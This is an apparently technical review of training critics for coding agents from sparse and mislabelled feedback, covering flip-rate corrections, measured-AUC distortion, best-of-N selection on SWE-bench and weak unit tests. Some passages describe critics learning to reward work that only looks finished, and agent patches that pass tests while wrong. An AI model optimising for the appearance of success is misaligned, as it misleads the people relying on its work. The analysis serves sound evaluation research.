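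The team can then train a critic on the volunteered ratings and correct its scores afterwards. In the example, the team would multiply the predicted odds of success by 10, which turns a score of 29% into 80%. One correction is enough if the ratio of propensities is similar for all kinds of work. To check that, the team needs separate samples for, say, web pages and data scripts, which raises the number of judgements to several hundred. The samples have to include segments without a commit, because code survival misses those. The engineer should judge by the user's standard, or the correction will mix two definitions of success.

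Better records can prevent some labels from going missing. If the product logs when a developer discards the agent's edits, the team can give that segment a survival of zero instead of no label. This label is noisy, because developers also discard edits when they no longer want the feature. It is still more informative than leaving the segment unlabeled, since most segments with missing labels are failures.

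A team that can't afford a sample can at least estimate the share of good sessions under several assumptions about who responds. With 8 positive and 20 negative ratings, the share is 29% if everyone is equally likely to respond, 50% if dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely as satisfied ones, and 71% if they are six times as likely. If the team would make the same decision at 29% and at 71%, it doesn't need a more exact figure.

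Comparing two versions of an agent is easier than measuring either one. If the ratio of propensities is the same for both, it multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the version with the higher share of positive ratings is better. But a new version can change who responds. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, sessions with GPT-5 contained 32% fewer user messages than those with Claude Sonnet 4, and users who send fewer messages seem less likely to leave a rating. A team that changes the underlying model should draw a new random sample for each version before trusting the difference in ratings.

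## Allowing for labels that are wrong

The feedback a team does receive can be wrong. A developer might merge an export button that silently drops the last row, or reject a working one because a colleague has already built one. The harm to a critic depends on how often labels are wrong, but even more on which work is mislabeled.

### Which labels go wrong

Some mistakes are random, such as clicking the wrong star, and are equally likely for every piece of work.

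Other mistakes depend on the class, meaning that failures are mislabeled at a different rate from successes. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking an AI system's annotations let more errors stand when they had to supply a correction for each annotation they marked as wrong. Treating rejected code as a failure causes the opposite mistake, since *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that most rejections of agents' pull requests had causes other than flawed code.

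Mistakes can also depend on the content, because users tend to approve what looks finished. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are. Something similar probably happens with code. According to *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), the median time to merge was under two minutes for performance improvements written by agents and more than two and a half hours for those written by people. Two minutes leaves little time for testing, though some developers may have checked the code before the pull request was opened. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged many changes that introduced code-quality warnings, and some that introduced security warnings nobody had visibly discussed.

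### How often people disagree

People agree fairly well on whether an agent completed a task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled 931 runs of phone agents as successes or failures, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. For agents that operate a desktop computer, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports agreement between 89.2% and 98.6%, depending on the agent. If two people each make mistakes independently with probability $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, so 88.4% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 6%.

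Preferences between chat responses are less stable. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. By the same formula, each judgement would have a 20% chance of being wrong, though some participants may have changed their minds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same answer to the same question 87 once and 54 another time.

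Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. Five annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared 120 pairs of answers, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the share of unanimous three-person judgements of correctness from 61% to 75%.

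Checking whether annotators agree won't catch mistakes they all make. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 agent runs that annotators had labelled successful and judged 8 to be failures. One task was to find the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot. The agent had stopped at a mattress listing with a phone screenshot, which looks right at a glance. With only 30 runs, the true share of wrong labels could be from about 12% to 46%.

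### The flip-rate model

Let $\mu$ be the probability that someone labels a true success as a failure, and $\nu$ the probability that someone labels a true failure as a success. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labelled segments are true successes, $\mu$ is 10% and $\nu$ is 30%.

| | Labelled success | Labelled failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Doesn't work | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

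The observed success rate $o$ mixes the successes that kept their label with the failures that lost theirs:

$$o=(1-\mu)\,t+\nu\,(1-t)$$

Here $t$ is the true success rate. In the example, $o$ is $0.54+0.12=0.66$. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the same equation for each individual example, with flip rates that can vary, and rearrange it to recover the true rate:

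$$t=\frac{o-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

This gives $(0.66-0.3)/0.6=0.6$, as it should. The sum $\mu+\nu$ must be below 1, because when it equals 1, people apply the "success" label equally often to good and bad work. Counting a user's silence as failure is a special case in which $\nu$ is 0 and $\mu$ is the share of satisfied users who stay silent.

If the flip rates are the same for all work, $o$ rises in a straight line from 0.3 to 0.9 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Given enough data, a critic trained on these labels will therefore rank work correctly, but its scores will all fall between 0.3 and 0.9. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) tested this by flipping 20% of the positive training labels and 40% of the negative ones. On clean test data, the AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.951 for a spam dataset and from 0.991 to 0.988 for images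 of handwritten digits. A team may therefore not need a correction if it only wants to choose among attempts, but it needs one if it wants calibrated scores.

### Correcting the loss

When the rates are known, a corrected loss can make up for the flips on average. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use the standard version:

$$\tilde\ell(1)=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(1)-\mu\,\ell(0)}{1-\mu-\nu},\qquad \tilde\ell(0)=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell(0)-\nu\,\ell(1)}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

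Here $\ell(1)$ is the ordinary loss if the work succeeded, $\ell(0)$ is the ordinary loss if it failed, and $\tilde\ell$ is the loss to use for each recorded label.

With cross-entropy, this is the same as changing the training targets. In the example, a success label becomes a target of $0.7/0.6=1.17$ and a failure label becomes $-0.3/0.6=-0.5$. True successes have a success label 90% of the time, so their average target is $0.9\times1.17-0.1\times0.5=1$. For true failures, the average is $0.3\times1.17-0.7\times0.5=0$. Both averages match the targets that correct labels would give.

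The correction works only on average, which can cause problems in a large network. No probability can reach 1.17, so training keeps raising the score of every segment labelled a success, including the 120 that don't work. Failure labels on similar segments normally limit this increase. But a network that can memorize individual traces can keep raising the scores of segments labelled successes while lowering those of similar segments labelled failures, and the corrected loss then falls without limit.

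Forward correction avoids this problem. It leaves the labels unchanged and converts the critic's prediction $p$ into the rate that the flip model implies, $(1-\mu)p+\nu(1-p)$, before comparing it with the label. It did worse than the corrected loss in Pan and colleagues' experiments, with an $R^2$ of 0.23 instead of 0.34 on the HelpSteer dataset. However, Pan and colleagues stopped training when validation results stopped improving, which limits memorization. Both methods are worth trying when training all 4 billion parameters of a critic on a few thousand labels.

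### Estimating the flip rates

The most direct way to estimate the rates is to have an engineer judge a random sample of labelled segments without seeing the labels. The share of working segments labelled as failures estimates $\mu$, and the share of non-working segments labelled as successes estimates $\nu$. Checking only the segments labelled as successes gives the share of those labels that are wrong, which in the example is 120 of 660, or 18%, although $\nu$ is 30%.

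Menon and colleagues (2015) also show how to estimate constant error rates from noisy labels alone. If some work is certain to succeed and some is certain to fail, the observed success rate runs from $\nu$ to $1-\mu$. Scores between 0.3 and 0.9 would therefore imply the rates in the example. But if even the safest kind of work succeeds only 95% of the time, the top score is 0.87 and the estimate of $\mu$ rises to 13%. An overconfident critic makes both estimates too low, because scores near 0 and 1 make the labels look almost perfect. In their tests, the estimates were fairly accurate when few labels were wrong and became more scattered as the noise increased.

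A moderate error in the rates mainly affects calibration. If $\nu$ is 30% but the team assumes 40%, it will estimate a true success rate of 52% instead of 60%. The order of the scores stays the same as long as the real rates are constant. Errors matter more as $\mu+\nu$ approaches 1, because the correction divides by $1-\mu-\nu$. When both rates are 40%, the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by five.

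Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, show that correcting for wrong labels can make a model less accurate. They trained a small language model on pairs of responses, flipping some of the preferences according to features of the text. A correction that assumed one flip rate for every pair helped when they flipped 10% to 30% of the pairs. When they flipped 40%, the model trained with this correction picked the better response in only 47.7% of clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% without it.

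### What wrong labels do to a measured AUC

Wrong labels in the test set make a critic look worse than it is, if the errors are random within each class. Let $\alpha$ be the share of success labels that are wrong and $\beta$ the share of failure labels that are wrong. Menon and colleagues' 2015 work proves that

$$\text{measured AUC}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true AUC}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

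Suppose a critic's true AUC is 0.82 and a fifth of the labels in each class are wrong. In a random pair of segments, one labelled a success and one labelled a failure, both labels are right with probability 0.64, and the critic's ordering then agrees with the labels 82% of the time. Both labels are wrong with probability 0.04, and the ordering then agrees with them only 18% of the time. In the remaining 32% of cases, the two segments actually belong to the same class, so the ordering agrees with the labels half the time. The measured AUC is $0.64\times0.82+0.04\times0.18+0.32\times0.5=0.69$.

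Even a perfect critic would score only 0.80 on this test set. Measured differences between critics also shrink, so a true gap of 0.05 appears as 0.03 and takes a larger test set to detect. Wrong labels distort measured calibration too. In the earlier example, a critic that correctly predicts 60% would appear to be 6 points too low.

The formula assumes that labelling errors are random among failures and random among successes. If people mislabel the same work that the critic misjudges, the measured AUC can be too high. Suppose users label work purely by whether it looks finished, and the critic scores it the same way. If a fifth of the labels in each class are again wrong, the critic's measured AUC is 1, but its true AUC is 0.80.

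A team therefore can't correct a measured AUC just by guessing how many labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues' best critic also had a measured AUC of 0.69 for code survival, but its true AUC could be higher or lower.

### Training with error rates that vary

Recent methods for reward models try to handle labeling errors that depend on the content. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, which leaves suspicious labels out of training. In each batch, it matches recorded labels with the model's predictions. A match gets a higher penalty when the label and the prediction belong to responses with different meanings, or when they disagree. The method finds the lowest total penalty for matching a set share of the labels, such as 80% if the team suspects that 20% are wrong, and trains only on those labels. A label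 that contradicts the predictions for similar responses gets a high penalty, so the method usually leaves it out.

CleanRM instead uses a separate network to estimate both flip rates for each response, then uses those rates to convert each noisy label into an estimated true label. It trains the network so that the estimated labels resemble those of similar responses in a small set with clean labels, then trains the reward model with the corrected loss.

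The table shows $R^2$ on clean test labels in the CleanRM experiments. The researchers held back 5% of the training data as clean labels and flipped some of the remaining labels. TrainRef is the strongest of the other methods that use clean labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for everything | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
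| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The negative figure means the uncorrected model did worse than predicting the average label every time. Using one flip rate for everything removed most of CleanRM's advantage, but that version also assumed successes and failures flip equally often, so the drop isn't due only to ignoring content. Better reward models also produced safer language models. After reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.4% on the safety test HarmBench with CleanRM's rewards, 74.9% with TrainRef's and 66.5% with the uncorrected model's.

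Xu and colleagues' method needs no clean labels. It alternates between training the language model and training a simple model that uses features of each pair, such as the lengths of the responses, to predict how likely its preference is to be flipped. With 40% of the preferences flipped, a small language model trained this way picked the better response in 70.8% of test pairs, compared with 51.9% without correction. Its own responses improved less. A language model judge preferred them to the starting model's responses 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% without correction.

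All these experiments used artificial errors that favoured the methods. Xu and colleagues flipped labels using the same type of model that their method fits, with features that include length. In the CleanRM experiments, the flip rates depended on another reward model's score, so the method could predict them from the text. Real mistakes may depend on things outside the text, such as whether the user ever changed the date filter.

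### When failures look finished

When label errors depend on the content, a critic can rank worse work above better work. Suppose 60% of data scripts work and users notice every failure, so 60% get a success label. Only 30% of dashboards work, but they look impressive, and users approve 60% of the broken ones. The observed success rate for dashboards is $0.3+0.7\times0.6=0.72$, so the critic ranks them above scripts. It will also learn to prefer whatever makes a dashboard look finished.

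As with missing feedback, the labels alone can't reveal this problem, because dashboards that work 72% of the time and are labeled perfectly would also produce a 72% success rate.

Menon and colleagues (2016) prove that labels with some content-dependent errors can still yield the right ranking. This holds, for example, if the error rate depends only on how borderline the work is, peaks where success and failure are equally likely, and is the same for successes and failures. Annotators who struggle with hard cases may roughly meet these conditions, but users who approve polished failures don't, because their errors depend on appearance and mostly consist of marking failures as successes.

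Filtering can make the problem worse. SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels are more consistent with similar examples than wrong ones are, but acknowledges that errors resembling a systematic pattern could break this assumption. For example, if most users approve broken dashboards and only one developer tests the dashboard's filter, that developer's correct label stands out, so the method would discard it and keep the wrong ones.

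A team needs labels from someone who runs the code, because more opinions from people who only look at it will repeat the same mistake. CleanRM's 5% would be only 213 of the 4,266 survival labels in Wang and colleagues' training data, compared with thousands in the larger chat datasets. With so few checks, it makes more sense to estimate error rates for a handful of groups than for every segment. For example, an engineer could test 100 changes that developers merged within two minutes and 100 that they reviewed for longer. If 30 of the quick merges are broken, the team can train on a target of 0.7 for quick merges instead of 1. The lower target stops the critic from treating a quick approval as proof of success, though it doesn't identify which quick merges are broken.

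## Testing the jointly trained critic

Wang and colleagues trained their critic on sparse and partly wrong labels, then tested it on new work. They used 1,547 real segments kept out of training and SWE-bench Verified, a human-curated set of 500 software issues with unit tests. OpenHands attempted every issue eight times, four times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model and four times with Claude Opus 4.5.

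On 148 of the issues, some attempts passed the tests and others failed. The main selection results cover only these mixed tasks, because a critic's choice makes no difference when all eight attempts pass or all eight fail. In the table, the AUC for real use measures how well each critic predicts the kind of label it learned from (merges for merge critics, code survival for survival critics).

| Training labels | AUC, real use | AUC, SWE-bench | Best-of-8, mixed tasks |
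|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark traces only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 0.59 | 45.6% |
| Merges | 0.64 | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and rubrics | 0.58 | 0.64 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 0.62 | 63.6% |
| Survival and rubrics, every line must survive | 0.69 | 0.62 | 73.8% |
| Survival and rubrics, half must survive | 0.54 | 0.66 | 72.1% |
| Survival and rubrics, regression | 0.51 | 0.62 | 45.6% |
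| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% |

### Predicting what developers keep

Training on real outcomes clearly helps a critic predict them. Critics trained only on benchmark traces did no better than guessing, while adding real outcome labels raised the AUC to 0.64 for merges and 0.65 for survival, even without rubrics. If the segments are independent, each figure has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.016, so these gains of 0.16 and 0.20 are very unlikely to be due to chance. The amount of data probably doesn't explain them either, because the survival critic had only 4,266 real labels on top of the 4,238 SWE-Gym attempts used to train the benchmark-only critic.

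Wang and colleagues also conclude that survival labels are better than merge labels, because with rubrics the AUC is 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merges. But the tests were different, since one critic predicted survival for 1,083 segments and the other predicted merges for 1,547. Without rubrics, the two critics' scores were almost the same.

Merges may be harder to predict because reviewers reject pull requests for many unrelated reasons. If every merge was a success, and the only true failures were the 35.7% of rejections in which Peralta and colleagues found a clear fault by the agent, even a perfect critic would have a measured AUC of only about 0.68. A fairer comparison would score both critics against both labels on the same segments.

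Rubrics raised the AUC for survival from 0.65 to 0.69 but lowered the AUC for merges from 0.64 to 0.58. Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop. Both changes could be partly due to chance, because the 1,547 segments come from only 386 conversations and segments from the same pull request share a merge decision. The true standard error could be twice the one from the simple calculation.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows how much assuming that data points are independent can affect results. The study compared human code with code from the agent Devin across 215 projects, using 22 versions of the analysis. When the researchers treated lines as independent, 15 versions showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for similarities between lines from the same project, only 3 versions did.

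The half-survival critic's AUC may be low because the test favoured the strict rule. Wang and colleagues' precision figures imply that about 54% of the test segments counted as successes for every survival critic, whichever rule it had learned. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have tested all of these critics against the same definition of success. It was probably the strict one, since the half-survival rule would normally count more segments as successes.

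Some other measures hide the differences between critics. The F1 score combines precision, the share of accepted work that succeeded, with recall, the share of successes that the critic accepted. For survival, the best critic scored 0.71, and the benchmark-only critic scored 0.70 by accepting almost everything. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a language model without special training had an F1 score of 0.75 but recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts.

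The share of failures that a critic catches is more informative. At the threshold Wang and colleagues used for their precision and recall figures, their best critic accepts 87% of the segments that survived intact but also about two-thirds of the others, so it would let most bad work through to the developer.

### Choosing among eight attempts

On the mixed tasks, the critic with survival labels and rubrics picked a passing attempt 73.8% of the time. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.738\times0.262/148}=0.036$, or 3.6 percentage points, so the critic's 15.9-point lead over random picks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

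The benefit of the rubrics is less certain. They raised the success rate by 10.2 points, or 15 tasks. If the two critics' picks were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 5.4 points. The actual standard error is probably smaller because both critics chose from the same attempts. Calculating it requires the number of tasks on which only one critic's pick succeeded, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

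The gain is also smaller across the whole benchmark, because on most tasks the critic's choice cannot change the result. On all 500 tasks, random picks passed 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the critic without rubrics and 77.8% for the critic with rubrics. The critic with rubrics gained 4.6 points over random picks, or 23 tasks, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. Perfect choices would reach about 86%, so this critic closes a little over a third of the gap between random and perfect choices.

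These results can't show how much a critic learns about benchmark tasks from human outcomes alone. The final critic was also trained on the SWE-Gym attempts, which are labeled by unit tests, and SWE-bench uses unit tests to define success too. A critic trained only on SWE-Gym picked worse than random, so the real traces must have helped. Training another critic without SWE-Gym would show how much the test labels contributed, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing this.

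A high AUC for real outcomes also didn't mean that a critic chose well on the benchmark. The merge critic without rubrics had an AUC of 0.64 and did no better than random picks, while the half-survival critic had an AUC of 0.54 and succeeded on 72.1% of the mixed tasks. This is partly because what developers accept differs from what unit tests check. But the AUC on SWE-bench doesn't explain the choices either, since it varies only from 0.59 to 0.66 while the best-of-8 results range from 45.6% to 73.8%.

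### Choosing the better attempt or the better model

The eight attempts at each task came from two models, which may explain most of the variation. Wang and colleagues also tested the critics on each model's attempts separately. The table shows the gain over random picks in percentage points, with four attempts per task for a single model and eight for both together.

| Training labels | Sonnet only | Opus only | Both models |
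|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark traces only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival and rubrics, every line must survive | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival and rubrics, half must survive | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival and rubrics, regression | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic without rubrics learned cues specific to Sonnet, and that rubrics produce a critic that works for both models. The strict-rule critic's gains are positive on both models, but small. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of mixed tasks for each model. With 100 tasks, the standard error would be about 5 points, so neither gain would be distinguishable from zero.

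The regression critic chose slightly better than random among attempts from either model alone, but 12.3 points worse than random when the two models' attempts were mixed. This is most likely because it gave higher scores to the weaker model's attempts. The half-survival critic did almost no better than random within either model, but much better than random in the mixed pool.

Wang and colleagues don't report the two models' success rates, which would help to check this explanation, but their other figures allow an estimate. The precision and recall on SWE-bench imply that 69% of the evaluated attempts passed, compared with 73.2% of all 4,000 attempts. The evaluation therefore probably covered only Sonnet's 2,000 attempts, which would make 69% Sonnet's success rate. The counts in the rubric tests also fit a set of 2,000 benchmark attempts combined with the 1,547 real segments. If so, the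 critic's average AUC of 0.78 for rubric features is partly based on benchmark attempts as well as real use.

If Sonnet passed 69% of the time, Opus passed about 77%, which is close to the 76.8% that *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports for Opus 4.5 with a different agent program. Both models have identical results outside the 148 mixed tasks, so the whole difference comes from those tasks. On them, Opus must have passed about 72% of the time and Sonnet about 44%.

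One baseline ignores the quality of the work and picks an Opus attempt whenever there is one. The opposite rule picks a Sonnet attempt whenever there is one. The estimates below assume that the K attempts are drawn at random from the eight.

| Method | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer Opus (estimate) | 66% | 72% | 72% |
| Critic with survival labels and rubrics | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
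| Always prefer Sonnet (estimate) | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Critic with benchmark traces only | 49.2% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| Random | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.9% |

The best critic's results are close to what a preference for Opus's attempts would produce, and the benchmark-only critic's are close to what a preference for Sonnet's would produce. Most of the 15.9-point gain therefore seems to come from telling the two models apart. Counting how often each critic chose each model's attempts would show whether this is right.

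A preference for Opus isn't necessarily a flaw. Its traces may contain better testing and debugging, which the critic learns from the rubrics to reward. But a team can get the same benefit by running only Opus. That would pass about 77% of all 500 tasks, so the critic's 77.8% adds less than a percentage point.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* includes a comparison with the best single model, which is needed when candidates come from several models. For each SWE-bench Verified task, a language model chose among three attempts, each from a different model. Its choices passed 78.2% of the time, 2.1 points above the average of the three models but only 1.4 points above the best of them, Opus 4.5.

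### Stopping at the first acceptable attempt

An agent can stop as soon as one attempt scores above a threshold, instead of producing eight and comparing them. Wang and colleagues tested this on the mixed tasks with a threshold of 0.5 and a limit of eight attempts, averaging over 100 random orders. They report that the best critic gained 17.7 points over random selection with an average of 1.35 attempts, 83% fewer than eight. OpenHands lists random selection as using eight attempts, but it needs only one, so early stopping uses 35% more attempts than random selection needs.

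The 17.7-point gain from early stopping is hard to reconcile with the critic's other results. If the gain is measured from the 57.9% success rate of random picks, early stopping succeeded 75.6% of the time, more than the 73.8% from comparing all eight attempts. Early stopping used 1.35 attempts on average, so the critic accepted about $1/1.35=74\%$ of them. For 75.6% of the accepted attempts to pass, it would have to accept about 97% of successes and only 43% of failures. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, those acceptance rates imply an AUC of about 0.93, but the reported AUC on SWE-bench is 0.62.

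The results for the weakest critics are another reason to doubt the baseline. The benchmark-only critic gained 12.9 points from early stopping and the regression critic gained 12.8, even though both did far worse than random selection when they could compare all eight attempts.

A baseline of about 45% would explain these figures. A critic that accepted attempts at random would succeed 57.9% of the time and appear to gain 12.9 points. The best critic would reach 62.7%. To do so, it would need to accept about 80% of successes and 66% of failures, which is plausible for a critic with an AUC of 0.62. Its real benefit over a single random attempt would be about 5 points. Sonnet's estimated success rate on the mixed tasks is also close to 45%, so the researchers may have compared early stopping with Sonnet's attempts alone, though nothing in the paper confirms this.

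The recall of 0.98 on SWE-bench doesn't fit the early-stopping result either. With a precision of 0.70 and a success rate of 69%, that recall means the critic accepts about 97% of attempts, so early stopping would take 1.03 attempts on average instead of the reported 1.35. The mismatch is much larger for the benchmark-only critic, which has a recall of 0.99 but needed 5.12 attempts. Wang and colleagues must have calculated recall at a threshold other than 0.5, perhaps the one that gives the highest F1 score.

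### Choosing traces for fine-tuning

A critic can also select examples for another model to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, an openly available coding model, on three sets of 3,673 real segments. One set contained every segment whose code had survived intact, another contained the segments the critic scored highest, and the third was a random sample. They tested each trained model on the 500 SWE-bench tasks.

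| Training segments | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random | 231 | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
| Code survived intact | 252 | 50.4% |

The model trained on critic-selected segments solved eight more tasks than the one trained on random segments, a difference of 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues see the critic's result as evidence that its scores help to identify useful examples, but each success rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Both this difference and the larger 19-task gain from surviving code could be due to chance. The paper reports only one result for each set, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

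The sets also differ in ways unrelated to quality. Every segment with surviving code contains at least one commit, while a random sample includes segments in which the agent only answered a question or produced nothing the developer kept. Some of the 3.8-point gain over the original model could come from training on segments that contain finished code. Training on a random sample of segments with commits would separate that effect from the effect of survival.

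These results give no reason for a team that already has several thousand surviving segments to replace them with the critic's choices. The critic might help a team with far fewer surviving segments, but that team would also have less data to train it. Here, the critic was trained on most of the survival labels used for the comparison set.

### A test plan for the released critic

As of December 2026, nobody outside OpenHands appears to have published a test of the released 4-billion-parameter critic. The OpenHands model page for the critic gives no accuracy figures. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes its accuracy on production data as high, but refers readers to the earlier results. Hu and Chong list the method among existing critics and leave comparisons with them to future work.

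The closest independent test used the rubric features without the trained critic. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had language models score attempts against OpenHands' fixed list of features. With eight attempts per SWE-bench task, the chosen attempts passed 58.4% of the time for Nemotron 3 Ultra, compared with 58.6% for random picks, and 62.0% for Qwen 3.6 27B, compared with 64.5%. The list alone therefore did not help in choosing attempts, although a trained critic could do better by learning how much each feature matters.

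Yao and colleagues also tested an older OpenHands critic, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on labels from unit tests. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reported that this critic raised the agent's success rate from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. When the critic chose among eight attempts by the newer models, its results ranged from 1.1 points below random choice to 1.8 points above. It received only the first 20 to 80 steps of each attempt, which may explain part of the decline, but the result is a good reason to retest a critic whenever the underlying model changes.

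A better test of the released critic would use real work from projects not used in its training. It would compare the critic's scores with merges, code survival and an engineer's judgement of a random sample of segments, including some without commits. As far as possible, all three comparisons should use the same segments. Error estimates should treat segments from one pull request as a group.

The benchmark attempts should come from models that are absent from the training data. The main result should be the gain within each model, and any test that pools attempts from several models should use the best single model as its baseline. Measuring a gain with a standard error of one point takes at least 2,000 tasks with mixed results. SWE-bench Verified supplied only 148, but several benchmarks together could provide enough. Training each version of the critic several times would show whether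 differences such as 73.8% against 72.1% are larger than the variation between training runs.

The test should also report calibration error and the share of failures that the critic catches. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller number of attempts in early stopping to better calibration, but they do not measure calibration. For early stopping, the test should report the success rate and average number of attempts at each threshold, compared with one random attempt. The threshold matters in practice because the paper used 0.5, while OpenHands sets 0.7 in a product example it marks as experimental.

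The test should also cover how the product uses the scores. Wang and Smith explain that the critic can score an agent while it is still working, and that a low score can stop the run or trigger another try. The published tests used finished, independent attempts. In the OpenHands example, a low score instead triggers a follow-up message to the agent, so the next try continues the same conversation and may repeat earlier mistakes. A team could test this by turning the critic on for randomly chosen sessions and comparing how much of the resulting code needs repair with and without it.

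## Checking how far unit tests can be trusted

Unit tests determined which of the critics' choices on SWE-bench counted as successes, so errors in the tests distort those results too. Several teams have measured these errors by writing extra tests, having engineers review the existing ones, or asking project maintainers whether they would accept the code.

### How tests become a reward

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch, a set of edits to the code. It never sees the tests used to grade the patch.

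OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. If $F$ and $P$ are the two sets, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every test in } F \text{ and } P \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

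With three fail-to-pass tests and 40 pass-to-pass tests, a patch that passes 42 of the 43 gets the same reward as an empty patch.

Newer benchmarks often keep this all-or-nothing rule. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) sets a series of tasks in one project, and most tasks also retest behaviour from earlier ones. When the task is to make code faster, the reward is $r=c\cdot v$, where $c$ is 1 if the outputs are still correct and $v$ is 1 if the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution.

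### A wrong patch that passes and a right one that fails

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong patch that passes. An issue in seaborn, a charting library, asks for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its x and y data. One agent's patch removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The original test has missing values in both x and y, and removing them leaves lists of equal length, so the patch passes. But if one of ten pairs is missing its x value, the patch is left with nine x values and ten y values and raises an error.

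A patch can also resolve the issue but break something that no test covers. The mathematics library SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, and a bug made it reject ordinary points too when users turned automatic evaluation off. Wang, Pradel and Liu's *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes an agent that fixed this by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted imaginary coordinates as well.

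OpenAI gives an example of the opposite error. An issue in pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, is a request for its diagrams to show the types that programmers declare. The human fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another one fails before the tests check any diagrams.

Tests can also check for work that the task description doesn't mention. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the SWE-bench task describes only one. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

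### How common the errors are

Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the human fix passed.

They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the human fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always an error, so they inspected a sample of 77. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't settle the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the behaviour.

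From this, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which adds about six percentage points to the agents' reported success rates. The estimate doesn't count any of the unsettled patches as wrong. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31%.

Yu and colleagues also generated new tests, and two experienced testers reviewed the disagreements. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. The program that reads results from the test log also misread test names when a result ran over two lines. Correcting it exposed 79 wrong patches, and the new tests and the corrected program together found 169. The corrections changed the rankings of 24.4% of leaderboard entries.

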